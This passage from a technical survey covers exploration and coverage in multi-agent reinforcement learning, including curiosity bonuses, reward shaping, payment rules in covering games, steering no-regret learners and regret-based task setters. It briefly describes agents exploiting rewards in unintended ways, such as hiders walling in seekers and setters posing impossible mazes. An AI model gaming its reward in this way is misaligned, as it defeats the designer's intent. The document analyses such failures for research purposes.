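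An opponent who plays a mixed strategy is another source of randomness that no model can predict. Suppose the opponent in the four-action game plays its equilibrium mixture, and the model predicts whether the agent will win, lose or draw. Surprise can be measured as $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual result. Paper, scissors and well each make all three results equally likely, so the average surprise is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ even for a perfect model. Rock loses two times in three and never draws, so its average surprise is only about 0.64. Once the model has learned these probabilities, the bonus is smaller for rock than for the actions the agent already uses.

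Random network distillation avoids much of this problem. One neural network, with fixed random weights, converts each state into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce them. The bonus is the second network's error. It depends only on the state the agent has reached, so it can fade even if that state was impossible to predict. In practice, the bonus works like a visit count when there are too many states to count visits to each one.

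A designer can also reward the agent for spreading its visits widely. Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, describe a version that estimates the entropy of visited states from distances:

$$r_t = \ln(d_k + 1),$$

where $d_k$ is the distance from the current observation to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the agent's other observations in the same episode. An agent that stays in one place soon has $d_k = 0$ and earns nothing. At a distance of 9 it earns about 2.3. Because the memory covers a single episode, this bonus starts afresh each time and doesn't wear out over training.

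### Two curious players in Pong

Suppose players in a ball game receive a reward of 1 for winning a point and −1 for losing it, plus a novelty bonus of 0.01 each for every exchange. If both expect a rally to last another 100 exchanges, with even chances of winning the point, continuing is worth 1 to each player, as much as a certain win now. The players are still opponents, but both benefit from keeping the ball in play. Similarly, the optimistic learners in the decoy games cooperated to reach positions that a real opponent would have blocked.

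In 2018 Burda and colleagues trained both sides of two-player Pong with curiosity as the only reward. The rallies grew longer during training, until they lasted so long that the Atari emulator malfunctioned, cycling through background colours and ignoring the players' moves. The researchers had seen related behaviour in single-player games, where curiosity-driven agents learned to avoid dying because death returned them to a familiar opening.

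This experiment shows that curiosity can produce long rallies, but it doesn't show how curiosity and competition combine. The two paddles shared the first layers of a network, and the learner chose from all combinations of their moves, so it resembled one agent playing both sides. It also received no reward for points, so it had no competing reason to end a rally. Burda and colleagues reported the length of play but not its variety, so we don't know whether the rallies covered many different positions.

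### A fixed bonus for rock

A round of the four-action game ends after one choice, so the players can't prolong it, and we can calculate the effect of a bonus exactly. Suppose the designer pays each player $b$ whenever it plays rock. If $q$ is the opponent's mixture, rock now earns more than well by

$$b - [q(\text{rock}) + q(\text{well})].$$

At the original equilibrium the bracket equals 1/3, so a smaller bonus leaves rock worse than well and has no effect on equilibrium play.

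Above 1/3, rock replaces well completely. The three actions still in use must earn the same, which for $b$ up to 1 requires

$$\text{rock } \tfrac{1}{3}, \quad \text{paper } \tfrac{1+b}{3}, \quad \text{scissors } \tfrac{1-b}{3}.$$

Raising the bonus within this range doesn't increase rock's share, because the players respond by playing more paper until rock earns no more than the alternatives. Above $b = 1$, the bonus exceeds what paper earns against rock, so both players choose rock every time.

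The table gives the equilibrium for four bonus sizes. The loss is how much a best responder with no bonus could win against the strategy in the original game.

| Bonus | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Well | Loss to best responder | $C_{0.05}$ | $\bar H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
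| 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

With a bonus of 0.5, the players start playing rock but stop playing well. They still cover only three actions, less evenly than before, and are now exploitable. Adding the same bonus to well wouldn't help, because well would regain its advantage and the players would drop rock again.

All four actions can appear together only when the bonus is exactly 1/3. A total probability of 1/3 can then be split between rock and well in any proportion, which gives the rearranged mixtures calculated earlier. A designer would have to know the payoffs exactly to choose this bonus, and even then the players could settle on never playing rock.

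With a bonus between 1/3 and 1, both players would earn $b$ a round by always choosing rock, three times their equilibrium payoff of $b/3$. But either could then do better by switching to paper, which earns 1. The novelty bonus gives the players a shared interest here too, but in a single round that interest isn't strong enough to stop them competing.

### A bonus that shrinks with use

A bonus that shrinks with visits takes the players through these equilibria in reverse. Suppose that the designer pays $10/\sqrt{N}$ for rock, where $N$ is the number of times the player has already chosen it, and that both players follow the equilibrium as the bonus changes. (A full count-based bonus would also pay for the other actions, but the players use those so often that the payments would soon be negligible.)

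For the first 100 rounds the bonus exceeds 1 and both players choose only rock. For about 2,400 more rounds they play rock a third of the time, along with paper and scissors, until each has chosen rock 900 times and the bonus has fallen to 1/3. They then return to paper, scissors and well. The count for rock stops growing, so the bonus stays just under 1/3, slightly too small to make rock worthwhile.

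Over a million rounds, each player chooses rock about 900 times, or 0.09% of the time. Doubling the bonus would quadruple the number of trials, but they would still end. As with the cycling agent, counting the actions used over the whole run would be misleading, because the players hardly ever have all four in use at once.

If a designer only needs to know what rock does, 900 trials are plenty, and it makes sense to let the bonus fade. The fading is a problem if the designer wants learners to keep playing rock, for example so that their opponents keep practising against it. In more complex games, though, a rival's new behaviour can create new situations, and so new reasons to explore, even without a bonus.

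### Hide-and-seek without a curiosity bonus

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, observed this in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an area with walls, boxes and ramps, and the agents could move objects and lock them in place. The hiders earned 1 at each step if all were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The agents received no reward for touching objects.

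At first the seekers chased the hiders. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and within 10 million more the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the area. After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built. Each successful strategy gave the other side a selfish reason to find a new one.

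For comparison, the researchers trained agents in the same kind of environment using only a count-based bonus of $0.1/\sqrt{N}$. When the count tracked only the boxes' positions, the agents moved the boxes a lot. When it also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe, they moved the boxes much less. With full observations, random network distillation did slightly better than counting. The designer had to decide which features mattered, whereas competition led the agents to the boxes and ramps without that choice.

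This comparison measures movement rather than coverage. An agent that leaves the boxes alone may still be visiting many new combinations of angles and speeds, which is what the bonus rewarded. The study compared competition with curiosity but didn't combine them, so it can't show whether a bonus would have helped the hiders and seekers. Competition also wasn't the only incentive to explore, since the training included a small entropy bonus for varied actions.

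Baker and colleagues then retrained the agents on five new tasks. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than the curious agents and the untrained ones on three of the tasks, but slightly worse than the curious agents at counting objects.

Competing agents also explore what helps them win, which may not be what the designer wanted. In one variant, the hiders had to protect food, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, while the seekers couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Agents can also run out of new strategies to discover. Baker and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents would get beyond the six stages in the original environment.

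### Discovering skills through self-play

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined competition with an intrinsic reward in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*. They trained simulated robots in sumo, fencing, air hockey and boxing. Each robot learned five or six skills that a person could later trigger with buttons.

The controller has two levels. Every ten steps, the upper level picks a skill, and the lower level turns that choice into movements. The upper level earns only the reward of the game, plus a term that discourages it from relying on a few skills. The lower level earns the game reward and an intrinsic reward,

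$$r_t = \ln q(z \mid s_t),$$

where $z$ is the current skill and $q$ is the probability that a classifier assigns to it after observing the robot's own posture and motion, $s_t$. With five skills, a classifier that guesses at random gives a reward of $\ln(1/5) \approx -1.61$. If it identifies the skill with certainty, the reward reaches its maximum of 0.

This reward doesn't shrink with visits, because the robot loses it if two skills become alike. But once the classifier can tell the skills apart, the robot gains little more by finding new ones. Rho and colleagues note that small, easily detected differences may be enough for the classifier, and that the intrinsic reward mainly assigns behaviours to skills. They rely on the game to make the behaviours useful.

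The robots trained against a pool of their earlier versions, with the most recent supplying 60–80% of the opponents. The upper level kept using several skills in all four games. To measure variety, the researchers had a language model describe videos of each skill and calculated how much the descriptions differed in meaning. By this measure, the skills were about twice as varied as the best competing method's for two of the three robot types, and 28% more varied for the third. People could also use the skills to steer robots through mazes, which were not part of the training.

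The competing methods searched for distinct skills without a game, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of having an opponent from that of having a useful goal. The measure also depends on how a language model describes movement. The method covers a handful of skills, and Rho and colleagues acknowledge that these are limited to what the game requires, so a boxing robot, for example, is unlikely to learn delicate work with its hands.

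### Curiosity in teams

Researchers have also tested curiosity bonuses in cooperative tasks, where agents share a reward. These experiments reveal two problems with the bonuses themselves, but the solutions may not work for competing agents.

A curiosity bonus can lead agents back to places they have already explored. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Never Explore Repeatedly in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that after 500,000 steps in a small maze, agents trained with an existing method had returned to the pattern of visits they showed around step 100,000. In their explanation, the neural networks that estimate the bonus lose accuracy on old places while learning about new ones, so familiar places seem new again. Their solution stores past observations permanently and reduces the bonus near them. It was the only method tested that earned the team reward in the maze. A designer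 who wants competing agents to keep exploring might not want this solution, because it makes the bonus fade more reliably.

The other problem is that teammates may all search the same area if each earns a bonus for what is new to itself. Aydeniz and colleagues try to reward each agent for its own contribution. At each step, they replace one agent's observation with its previous one, leaving its teammates' unchanged, and estimate how much this changes the likelihood of what the team has seen. They report faster learning in tasks where the team earns a reward only if several agents coordinate, and even better results when they add the entropy bonus described earlier.

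A team may need only one member to search an area. Rivals don't necessarily waste effort by searching the same area, because a competitor usually can't rely on what its opponent has seen.

The *PIMAEX* method instead rewards agents for influencing one another towards new states. Kölle and colleagues report that agents with this reward outperformed agents without it in a task with misleading rewards. In a contest, it could encourage a player to lead its opponent into unfamiliar positions. However, their formula can also give an agent a share of the ordinary rewards earned by the agents it influences. In a contest, that share would reward a player for helping its opponent win, so the designer would have to remove it.

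### Making coverage part of the payoff

A bonus based on visit counts or prediction errors fades because both depend on everything an agent has done so far. A designer can avoid this by basing the bonus on how the agent's current strategy distributes its visits. *Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt and colleagues, 2024) gives a general theory of games with such payoffs.

In an ordinary Markov game, players move through a series of states and add up their rewards. In a convex Markov game, a player's payoff can depend on its whole pattern of visits, which Gemp and colleagues describe with the occupancy measure

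$$\mu_i(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t = s,\; a_{i,t} = a).$$

This is the share of time that player $i$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting less according to the discount factor $\gamma$. The payoff must be concave in the player's own occupancy measure, meaning that an average of two patterns of visits is worth at least the average of their values. Entropy satisfies this condition, so the payoff can be

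$$u_i = \sum_{s,a}\mu_i(s,a)\,r_i(s,a) + \tau H(\mu_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the expected reward given the other players' strategies and $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus.

As with entropy regularisation, a positive $\tau$ keeps every action in use at equilibrium. With this payoff, that holds in every state the player can reach, though an action's share can be tiny if it earns much less than the best action and $\tau$ is small.

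The same formula limits how much ordinary reward a player gives up for this coverage. At equilibrium, a player that changed its strategy to earn more ordinary reward would lose at least as much in entropy bonus. The bonus is at most $\tau$ times the logarithm of the number of state–action pairs, so the reward given up is also at most that amount. With 100 states, four actions and $\tau = 0.01$, the player gives up at most 0.06 per step.

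Entropy of visits differs from entropy of action choices. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads to one room, and the right door leads to a choice of four. An agent that chooses uniformly at random each time goes to the left room half the time and to each of the others one time in eight. To visit all five equally, it has to go right 80% of the time, which makes its choice of door less random. In the four-action game, which has only one state, the two kinds of entropy are identical.

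Gemp and colleagues prove that every convex Markov game has an equilibrium in which each player uses a single policy, which may choose actions at random. The usual proof doesn't work because averaging two policies doesn't average how often they visit each state, so the average of two best policies may not be a best policy.

Their experiments use the entropy bonus to find a good equilibrium, then reduce the bonus towards zero. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players can cooperate or defect, a large bonus makes them visit every combination, including joint cooperation. Once the bonus had shrunk, the players still cooperated 73% of the time after a round in which both had cooperated. Each player's average payoff was 0.47, compared with 0.33 for constant defection. Temporary exploration therefore had a lasting effect on which equilibrium the players reached. That effect can't raise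 payoffs in a two-player zero-sum game, where each player gets the same payoff at every equilibrium. A designer who wants continued coverage would have to keep the bonus in place.

Reaching such an equilibrium through learning is harder than proving that it exists. Gemp and colleagues' method requires full knowledge of how the game works and is not guaranteed to succeed. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) proves that two players can learn an approximate equilibrium from their own experience, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. The proof assumes that both players keep choosing random actions at a fixed rate and that their payoffs are exact opposites.

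Two rivals who each earn an entropy bonus don't meet the second assumption, since their payoffs add up to the sum of the two bonuses instead of zero. The designer could make the payoffs opposite by subtracting each player's bonus from the other's payoff. But then a player could gain by confining its opponent to a few states, which might reduce the coverage the bonus was meant to provide.

*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) extends the theory to payoffs that depend on everyone's visits together, such as a reward for a team of robots that patrols an area evenly. Its learning guarantees apply to the potential games described earlier, so they suit agents with common interests. Rivals who each earn a bonus for their own visits generally fall outside both sets of guarantees. Their game has an equilibrium with broad coverage, but they may not learn to play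 it.

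## Can changing the rewards make equilibrium and coverage agree?

A designer can choose rewards that make agents spread out at equilibrium, although some equilibria may still cover only about half of what is possible. The safest known way of adding rewards leaves every equilibrium unchanged, so it doesn't help.

### Shaping that leaves the equilibria alone

Reward shaping means adding extra reward terms to guide learning. A careless term can change the agent's goal. For example, if a football agent gets a small reward each time it wins the ball, it may get the most reward by repeatedly losing the ball and winning it back.

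Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, avoid this with a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that the designer assigns to each state. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor that the agent already uses. Entering a state with a high potential earns a bonus, and leaving it costs the agent the same amount. Over $T$ steps the discounted bonuses add up to

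$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The same is true if the game never ends, provided $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and an agent passes through states with potentials of 0, 2, 5 and 0. Its bonuses are 1.8, 2.5 and −5, and their discounted sum is 1.8 + 2.25 − 4.05 = 0.

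The agent can't change the state it starts in, so shaping adds the same constant to the return of every strategy and the best strategy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any extra reward that doesn't have this form (apart from rescaling the rewards) may make a worse strategy look best.

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends the single-agent result to several learners. When the other agents' strategies are fixed, the single-agent result applies, so shaping doesn't change an agent's best response. The Nash equilibria are therefore the same however many agents receive shaping rewards. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko) shows that this still holds if the potentials change during training.

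Shaping does change how agents learn. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a single learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial estimates are higher by $\Phi(s)$ in each state. Devlin and Kudenko prove the same for several learners. Shaping therefore works like optimistic initial estimates. An agent that starts with an estimate of 1 for a worthless position, and uses a step size of 0.1, still values it at about 0.35 after ten visits and 0.12 after twenty. In the meantime, the inflated estimate gives the agent a reason to visit that position.

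Reward shaping can affect what several learners end up doing, because each agent's early exploration changes what the others experience. Devlin and Kudenko point out that the agents may reach a different equilibrium of the original game, and that earlier applications of shaping had raised the chance of reaching a better one. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tests three shaping schemes in KeepAway, a simulated football exercise. The schemes reward behaviour such as keeping a minimum distance from team-mates. Shaping several learners at once could shorten training.

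None of this can bring rock into play in the four-action game. The game has only one equilibrium, so there is no other to reach. It also has only one state, so shaping raises the estimates of all four actions equally. A designer could try to avoid this by treating "has just played rock" as a separate state with a potential of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent would then receive a bonus of 0.9 for playing rock and a penalty of 1 in the next round. Discounted, that penalty is 0.9, which cancels the bonus.

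### Paying agents for what they add

To make equilibrium play cover more, the designer has to change what the game rewards. In covering games, agents choose sites, and the designer wants the chosen sites to have the highest total value. How close equilibrium play comes to that goal depends heavily on the payment rule.

Suppose that two agents choose between a site worth 10 and a site worth 4. The designer could split a shared site's value equally, or pay each agent only what its presence adds to the total:

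| Choices | Value covered | Pay with an equal split | Pay for what each adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the 10 site | 10 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| One at each site | 14 | 10 and 4 | 10 and 4 |
| Both at the 4 site | 4 | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

With an equal split, both agents go to the better site, because half of 10 is more than 4, and the other site stays empty. The foragers in the earlier model spread out under an equal split because their second site was worth more than half of the first. Under the other rule, an agent that joins its rival adds nothing, so it earns nothing. The agents therefore spread out and cover both sites, for a total value of 14.

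The second rule works because it ties each agent's payoff to the designer's goal. If $W(a)$ is the total value covered when the agents make choices $a$, and $a_{-i}$ is the same set of choices without agent $i$, the agent earns

$$u_i(a) = W(a) - W(a_{-i}).$$

The last term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ does, so when the agent switches sites, its own payoff changes by exactly as much as the total. The best arrangement is always an equilibrium, since no switch can raise the total. When agents take turns moving to sites that give them higher payoffs, every move raises the total, so they must eventually stop.

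The agents may not stop at the best arrangement, however. They also have a mixed equilibrium in which each goes to the site worth 10 with probability 5/7, which covers only 11.1 on average. This is a minor worry, because the result of Flokas and colleagues implies that many standard learners won't settle stably at a mixed equilibrium. But an equilibrium in which nobody randomises can also be poor.

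### The worst equilibrium and the best

Suppose agent 1 can take site X or site Z, each worth 1, while agent 2 can take X or a worthless site Y. The best arrangement puts agent 1 at Z and agent 2 at X, for a total of 2. But if agent 1 is at X and agent 2 is at Y, the total is 1 and neither agent can gain by moving. Agent 1 would still earn 1 at Z, and agent 2 would add nothing at X. If Z is worth 0.99 and Y is worth 0.01, both agents strictly prefer to stay, so the problem doesn't depend on ties.

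The agents at a Nash equilibrium cover at least half as much value as the best arrangement does. Adrian Vetta proved this in 2002 for a broad class of games, and the argument is short when each agent picks one site. Suppose the best arrangement covers a site that the equilibrium misses. An agent that the best arrangement puts there could move to the site and receive its full value, since no other agent is there. At equilibrium no agent gains by moving, so that agent must already receive at least as much. Summed over all such agents, the missed value is at most the agents' total reward, which is at most the value they cover. The best arrangement is therefore worth at most twice the equilibrium.

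Other payment rules can improve on this guarantee, but they bring back crowding. Suppose two agents at the same site each earn a fraction $c$ of its value. Paying each agent for what it adds corresponds to $c = 0$, and an equal split to $c = 1/2$. In the example above, a positive $c$ lets agent 2 earn something by moving to X, which then gives agent 1 a reason to leave for Z. If Y is worth at least $c$, though, agent 2 stays there, and the agents can cover as little as $(1+c)/2$ of the best total. Crowding returns because both agents stay at one site if the alternative is worth less than $c$ times as much, and they can then cover as little as $1/(1+c)$ of the best total.

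These two cases turn out to be the worst ones for two agents that pick one site each and don't randomise. The guarantees are therefore:

| Share $c$ | Worst equilibrium covers at least | Best equilibrium covers at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 83% |
| 0.41 | 71% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 67% |

Raising the share from 0 to about 0.41 improves the coverage guaranteed at the worst equilibrium, but then an equilibrium with optimal coverage is no longer guaranteed to exist. Above 0.41, the guarantees for both the worst and the best equilibrium get weaker.

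With many agents, an equal split can do almost as badly as paying for what each adds. Suppose that ten agents can choose a site worth 10 or any of nine sites worth just under 1 each. All ten crowd onto the big site, where each earns 1, and together they cover about 10 of a possible 19. Martin Gairing found a better rule in 2009. When $k$ agents share a site, each earns a fraction $f(k)$ of its value, where

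$$f(1) = 1, \qquad f(k+1) = k\,f(k) - \frac{1}{e-1}.$$

The first few shares are 1, 0.42, 0.25 and 0.18, so the reward drops faster than under an equal split. In the example, six agents stay at the big site, since a seventh would earn only 0.95 there, and the other four spread out, which brings the total covered to about 14. This rule guarantees at least $1 - 1/e$ of the best total, or about 63%, whatever the sites are worth.

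Vinod Ramaswamy, Dario Paccagnan and Jason Marden later showed that the trade-off in the two-agent table is unavoidable in general, and calculated its exact limits. If a rule guarantees that the best equilibrium is optimal, it can guarantee only half of the optimum at the worst one. If it guarantees 63% of the optimum at the worst equilibrium, it can guarantee no more than 63% at the best. These limits apply to rules that depend only on how many agents are at a site. Giving agents more information about the whole system can produce better guarantees.

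A designer who can restart training many times and keep the best result should therefore reward each agent for what it adds. If the agents will settle only once, with nobody checking the outcome, a rule like Gairing's is safer. Either way, the designer needs a list of sites and a value for each. If the list treats two different positions as the same site, the reward rule discourages agents from visiting both.

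### Paying players to differ

The four-action game is a contest, so replacing its rewards entirely would defeat the purpose. But the designer can add a payment in the same spirit, giving each player $b$ whenever its action differs from its opponent's. If the opponent's mixture is $q$, well now earns more than rock by

$$(1+b)\,q(\text{rock}) + (1-b)\,q(\text{well}).$$

When $b$ is below 1, this is positive whenever the opponent uses either action, and equilibrium play still leaves rock out. When $b$ is above 1, the players can divide the actions between them. In one equilibrium, one player chooses rock or paper with equal probability, and the other does the same with scissors and well. They never pick the same action, so both always receive $b$. Neither has an advantage in the game, since rock beats scissors but loses to well, and paper beats well but loses to scissors. A player that switched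 to one of its opponent's actions could gain at most half a point a round in the game, but would lose $b$ half the time.

Together the two players use all four actions equally often, so $\bar H$ for the pair is 1. No fixed bonus for rock achieved this, because a fixed bonus is just as large when both players choose rock. In another equilibrium, each player uses all four actions, playing about 10% rock, 35% paper, 26% scissors and 29% well when $b = 2$.

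This approach has serious drawbacks. The added reward has to be at least as large as the reward for winning, and in the divided equilibrium either player could lose half a point a round to a best responder in the original game. Coverage of opponents also suffers, because the player that uses rock and paper never practises against rock or paper. As with the curiosity bonuses, the players now share an interest, in this case avoiding each other's moves.

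### Steering learners with small payments

If the original game already has an equilibrium that the designer likes, the payments can be much smaller. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator that watches learners play a game repeatedly and can pay them but never fine them. All it knows about their algorithms is that their average regret shrinks towards zero, as it does for multiplicative weights.

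Suppose that all payoffs in the game lie between 0 and 1, and the target is an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. After each round, the mediator gives a player:

- nothing, if the player didn't play its target action;
- a small amount $\alpha$, if everyone played their target actions;
- $1 + \alpha$, if the player did but somebody else didn't.

The large payment compensates a player if the others deviate from the target. It ensures that the target action earns at least $\alpha$ more than any alternative, whatever the others do. When everyone plays the target, no one gets the large payment and each player receives only $\alpha$.

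The calculation of the cost is simple for two players. Every round away from the target action adds at least $\alpha$ to a player's regret, so if average regret is $r$, the player misses its target in at most a fraction $r/\alpha$ of rounds. The average payment to each is then at most

$$\alpha + \frac{r}{\alpha},$$

which is smallest at $\alpha = \sqrt{r}$. If total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, $r$ is about 0.001 after a million rounds. The mediator can set $\alpha$ to about 0.03, and it pays each player no more than about 0.06 a round. After 100 million rounds, the limit falls to 0.02.

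The average payment approaches zero, but the total keeps growing, from at most about 63,000 per player to at most 2 million in this example. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total is enough in general. In their counterexample, two learners prefer to return to a bad equilibrium whenever the payments leave it an equilibrium. To move them away, the mediator has to offer more than half a point, which the learners can then collect. A budget of $B$ therefore runs out after at most $2B$ such rounds, and a slowly growing allowance of regret covers all of them.

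Steering complements the rule that pays agents for what they add. In the example with sites X, Y and Z, the good arrangement is already an equilibrium under that rule, so a mediator can raise the agents' total from 1 to 2 with payments that average almost nothing in the long run.

However, the target has to be an equilibrium. If a player would gain by leaving it, the mediator has to make up the difference every round for as long as it wants the player to stay. For example, under the equal split of the sites worth 10 and 4, the agent at the smaller site earns 4 but could earn 5 by moving, so the mediator must pay it at least 1 a round to stay. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Monderer and Tennenholtz that only Nash equilibria can be put in place without any actual payment at the target. In the four-action game, the mediator would also have to keep refunding what a player loses by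 choosing rock.

Steering learners to a mixed equilibrium takes more than payments. Zhang and colleagues describe a game in which two players earn 1 for choosing the same action and −1 otherwise, and the mediator wants each to choose by tossing a coin. No scheme of vanishing payments works if the learners prefer a settled choice whenever one is available. The solution is for the mediator to draw actions at random, privately recommend one to each player and pay players for following the recommendation. Following a recommendation requires no randomness from the players, so the earlier method applies. In the four-action game, this could hold the players at the usual equilibrium and stop them circling, but they still wouldn't play rock.

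Games with several moves are harder. If the mediator can see the players' complete strategies, including what they would have done in positions that didn't arise, the results stay much the same. But if it sees only the moves actually played, no fixed limit on a single payment works for all games, because the position where a payment would change what a player does may rarely occur. Zhang and colleagues solve this by letting the largest payment grow with the length of training, but convergence is then much slower. After a million rounds, the bound on the average payment is about 0.18 instead of 0.03, leaving out factors that depend on the game.

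Steering also guarantees only the outcomes that play reaches. The players' plans for positions off the path may differ from the target, so steering can lead them to a better equilibrium without teaching them anything about the positions this equilibrium avoids.

In another version, the mediator doesn't need to know the best equilibrium in advance. It starts with an objective and finds the best equilibrium while steering towards it. A designer could use the value of the sites covered in each round as the objective. The entropy $\bar H$ of a whole training run wouldn't fit, because the objective must give a score to each individual outcome.

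### Rewarding a task-setter for regret

So far the designer has had to list the sites or choose a target. Another approach trains a second agent, the setter, to find what the first agent, the solver, hasn't learned. The setter creates tasks, such as mazes, and the solver tries to complete them. It is hard to choose the setter's reward. If the reward is higher when the solver fails, the setter can produce mazes with no exit, and if it is higher when the solver succeeds, the setter can produce empty rooms.

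PAIRED, introduced by Dennis and colleagues in 2020, rewards the setter for regret, which is how much better the solver could have done on the same task. It estimates regret by training a second solver and subtracting the first solver's result from the second's. An impossible maze gives 0 − 0 = 0 and a trivial one gives 1 − 1 = 0. The setter gets a positive reward only when the second solver does better than the first, as in 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

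In a competitive game, the learner's task depends on the opponent as well as the environment. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* presents MAESTRO, which keeps a collection of opponents and, for each one, a store of environments where the learner's regret against that opponent is high. It then trains the learner on high-regret pairs of opponent and environment. Choosing opponents and environments separately could miss these pairs, since a racing track may be hard only against a particular driver. The environments MAESTRO chose became more complex during training, with denser walls in a laser-tag game and sharper turns in a car-racing game.

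Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, use one large language model as both setter and solver. In its first role the model writes a task as a small program, which defines the rules, the possible moves and the scoring. It also writes a hint that gives the main idea but not the answer. In its second role it attempts the task with and without the hint. The estimate of regret is

$$\text{average score with the hint} - \text{average score without it}.$$

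This method replaces PAIRED's second solver with the first solver given extra information in the form of a hint. In one audio task, the hint raised the solver's average from 0.30 to 0.65, for a regret of 0.35.

Liu and colleagues analyse an idealised version of this game, in which the setter chooses how often to pose each task in a finite set and the solver chooses a policy from those its training could produce. They prove that at any pure equilibrium, where the solver commits to a single policy, the solver does as well as possible without hints on every task in the set, including tasks the setter never poses.

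The proof relies on three assumptions:

1. The setter poses only valid tasks that run correctly.
2. With the hint, any policy does as well on a task as the best available policy does without it.
3. Whatever a policy achieves with hints, some single available policy achieves without them on all the tasks at once.

By the third assumption, one available policy is optimal on every task. The solver is playing a best response, so it must do as well as that policy on every task the setter poses, and the setter earns zero. If the solver fell short on any other task, the setter could earn more than zero by switching to that task. That can't happen at equilibrium, so the solver must be optimal on every task.

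The theorem depends most on the third assumption. A solver might have room to learn either of two tasks but not both. The setter then always picks the task the solver can't do, the solver learns it and forgets the other, and the cycle repeats. Like rock-paper-scissors, this game has no pure equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't apply. The second assumption matters too, because if a hint is useless, the regret is zero and the setter ignores a task the solver could still learn. "As well as possible" means only as well as the solver's training allows, so a weak solver may pass this test with poor scores.

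A designer who wants coverage also has to deal with the fact that the equilibrium doesn't guarantee varied tasks. Once the solver is optimal everywhere, every task gives the setter zero reward, so posing the same task forever is as good as any other choice. The theorem guarantees that the solver has no gaps left in its abilities, but variety in the tasks has to come from the path that training takes.

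In practice, Liu and colleagues based 40% of the setter's reward on regret, counting negative regret as zero, and 60% on difficulty. The difficulty part was highest for tasks that the solver won between 40% and 60% of the time. It can therefore reward a task with nothing to learn, such as guessing coin flips, where the win rate is 50% however good the solver is. The theorem doesn't cover this mixed reward, and Liu and colleagues say they have no proof that regret leads to the best sequence of tasks.

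With a 30-billion-parameter model, the method raised the solver's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning from 50.2 to 58.3. The better of two methods that trained on fixed collections of tasks reached 53.0, and training with a reward based on how far the solver's results departed from its recent average reached 55.9. The two smaller models' scores also rose, but their estimated regret was negative for long stretches, which suggests that their hints often misled the solver.

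The variety of the tasks came mostly from the setter's source documents rather than from its reward. The setter normally began from documents sampled from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science texts. Liu and colleagues measured diversity as the effective number of distinct tasks divided by the number sampled, so 1 means every task is different. The score was 0.68 with the documents and 0.04 without. At one stage, the setter without documents produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row, although its reward still included regret. A version that kept the documents but removed both the setter's training and its memory of earlier tasks scored 0.70.

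Training the setter changed the difficulty of the tasks. For example, the share of physics tasks that included the relevant formula at the start fell from 25% to 5%. But people had chosen the range of subjects, through the documents and a list of six skills to test, such as spatial reasoning and logical deduction. When Liu and colleagues cut the list to two skills, the solver's average score reached only 53.7.

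## Does keeping play permanently random solve the problem?

Permanent randomness solves part of the problem. It keeps every action in use, and it can make competing learners settle in games where they would otherwise cycle. But it makes them easier to beat, and it rarely takes them to positions many moves away.

### The logit equilibrium

An entropy bonus that never fades changes where play settles. As explained earlier, an agent with entropy weight $\tau$ does best against fixed opponents by playing each action with probability proportional to $e^{u(a)/\tau}$. When every player follows this rule at once, the result is a logit equilibrium:

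$$\pi_i(a) = \frac{e^{u_i(a,\pi_{-i})/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{u_i(b,\pi_{-i})/\tau}} \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and action } a.$$

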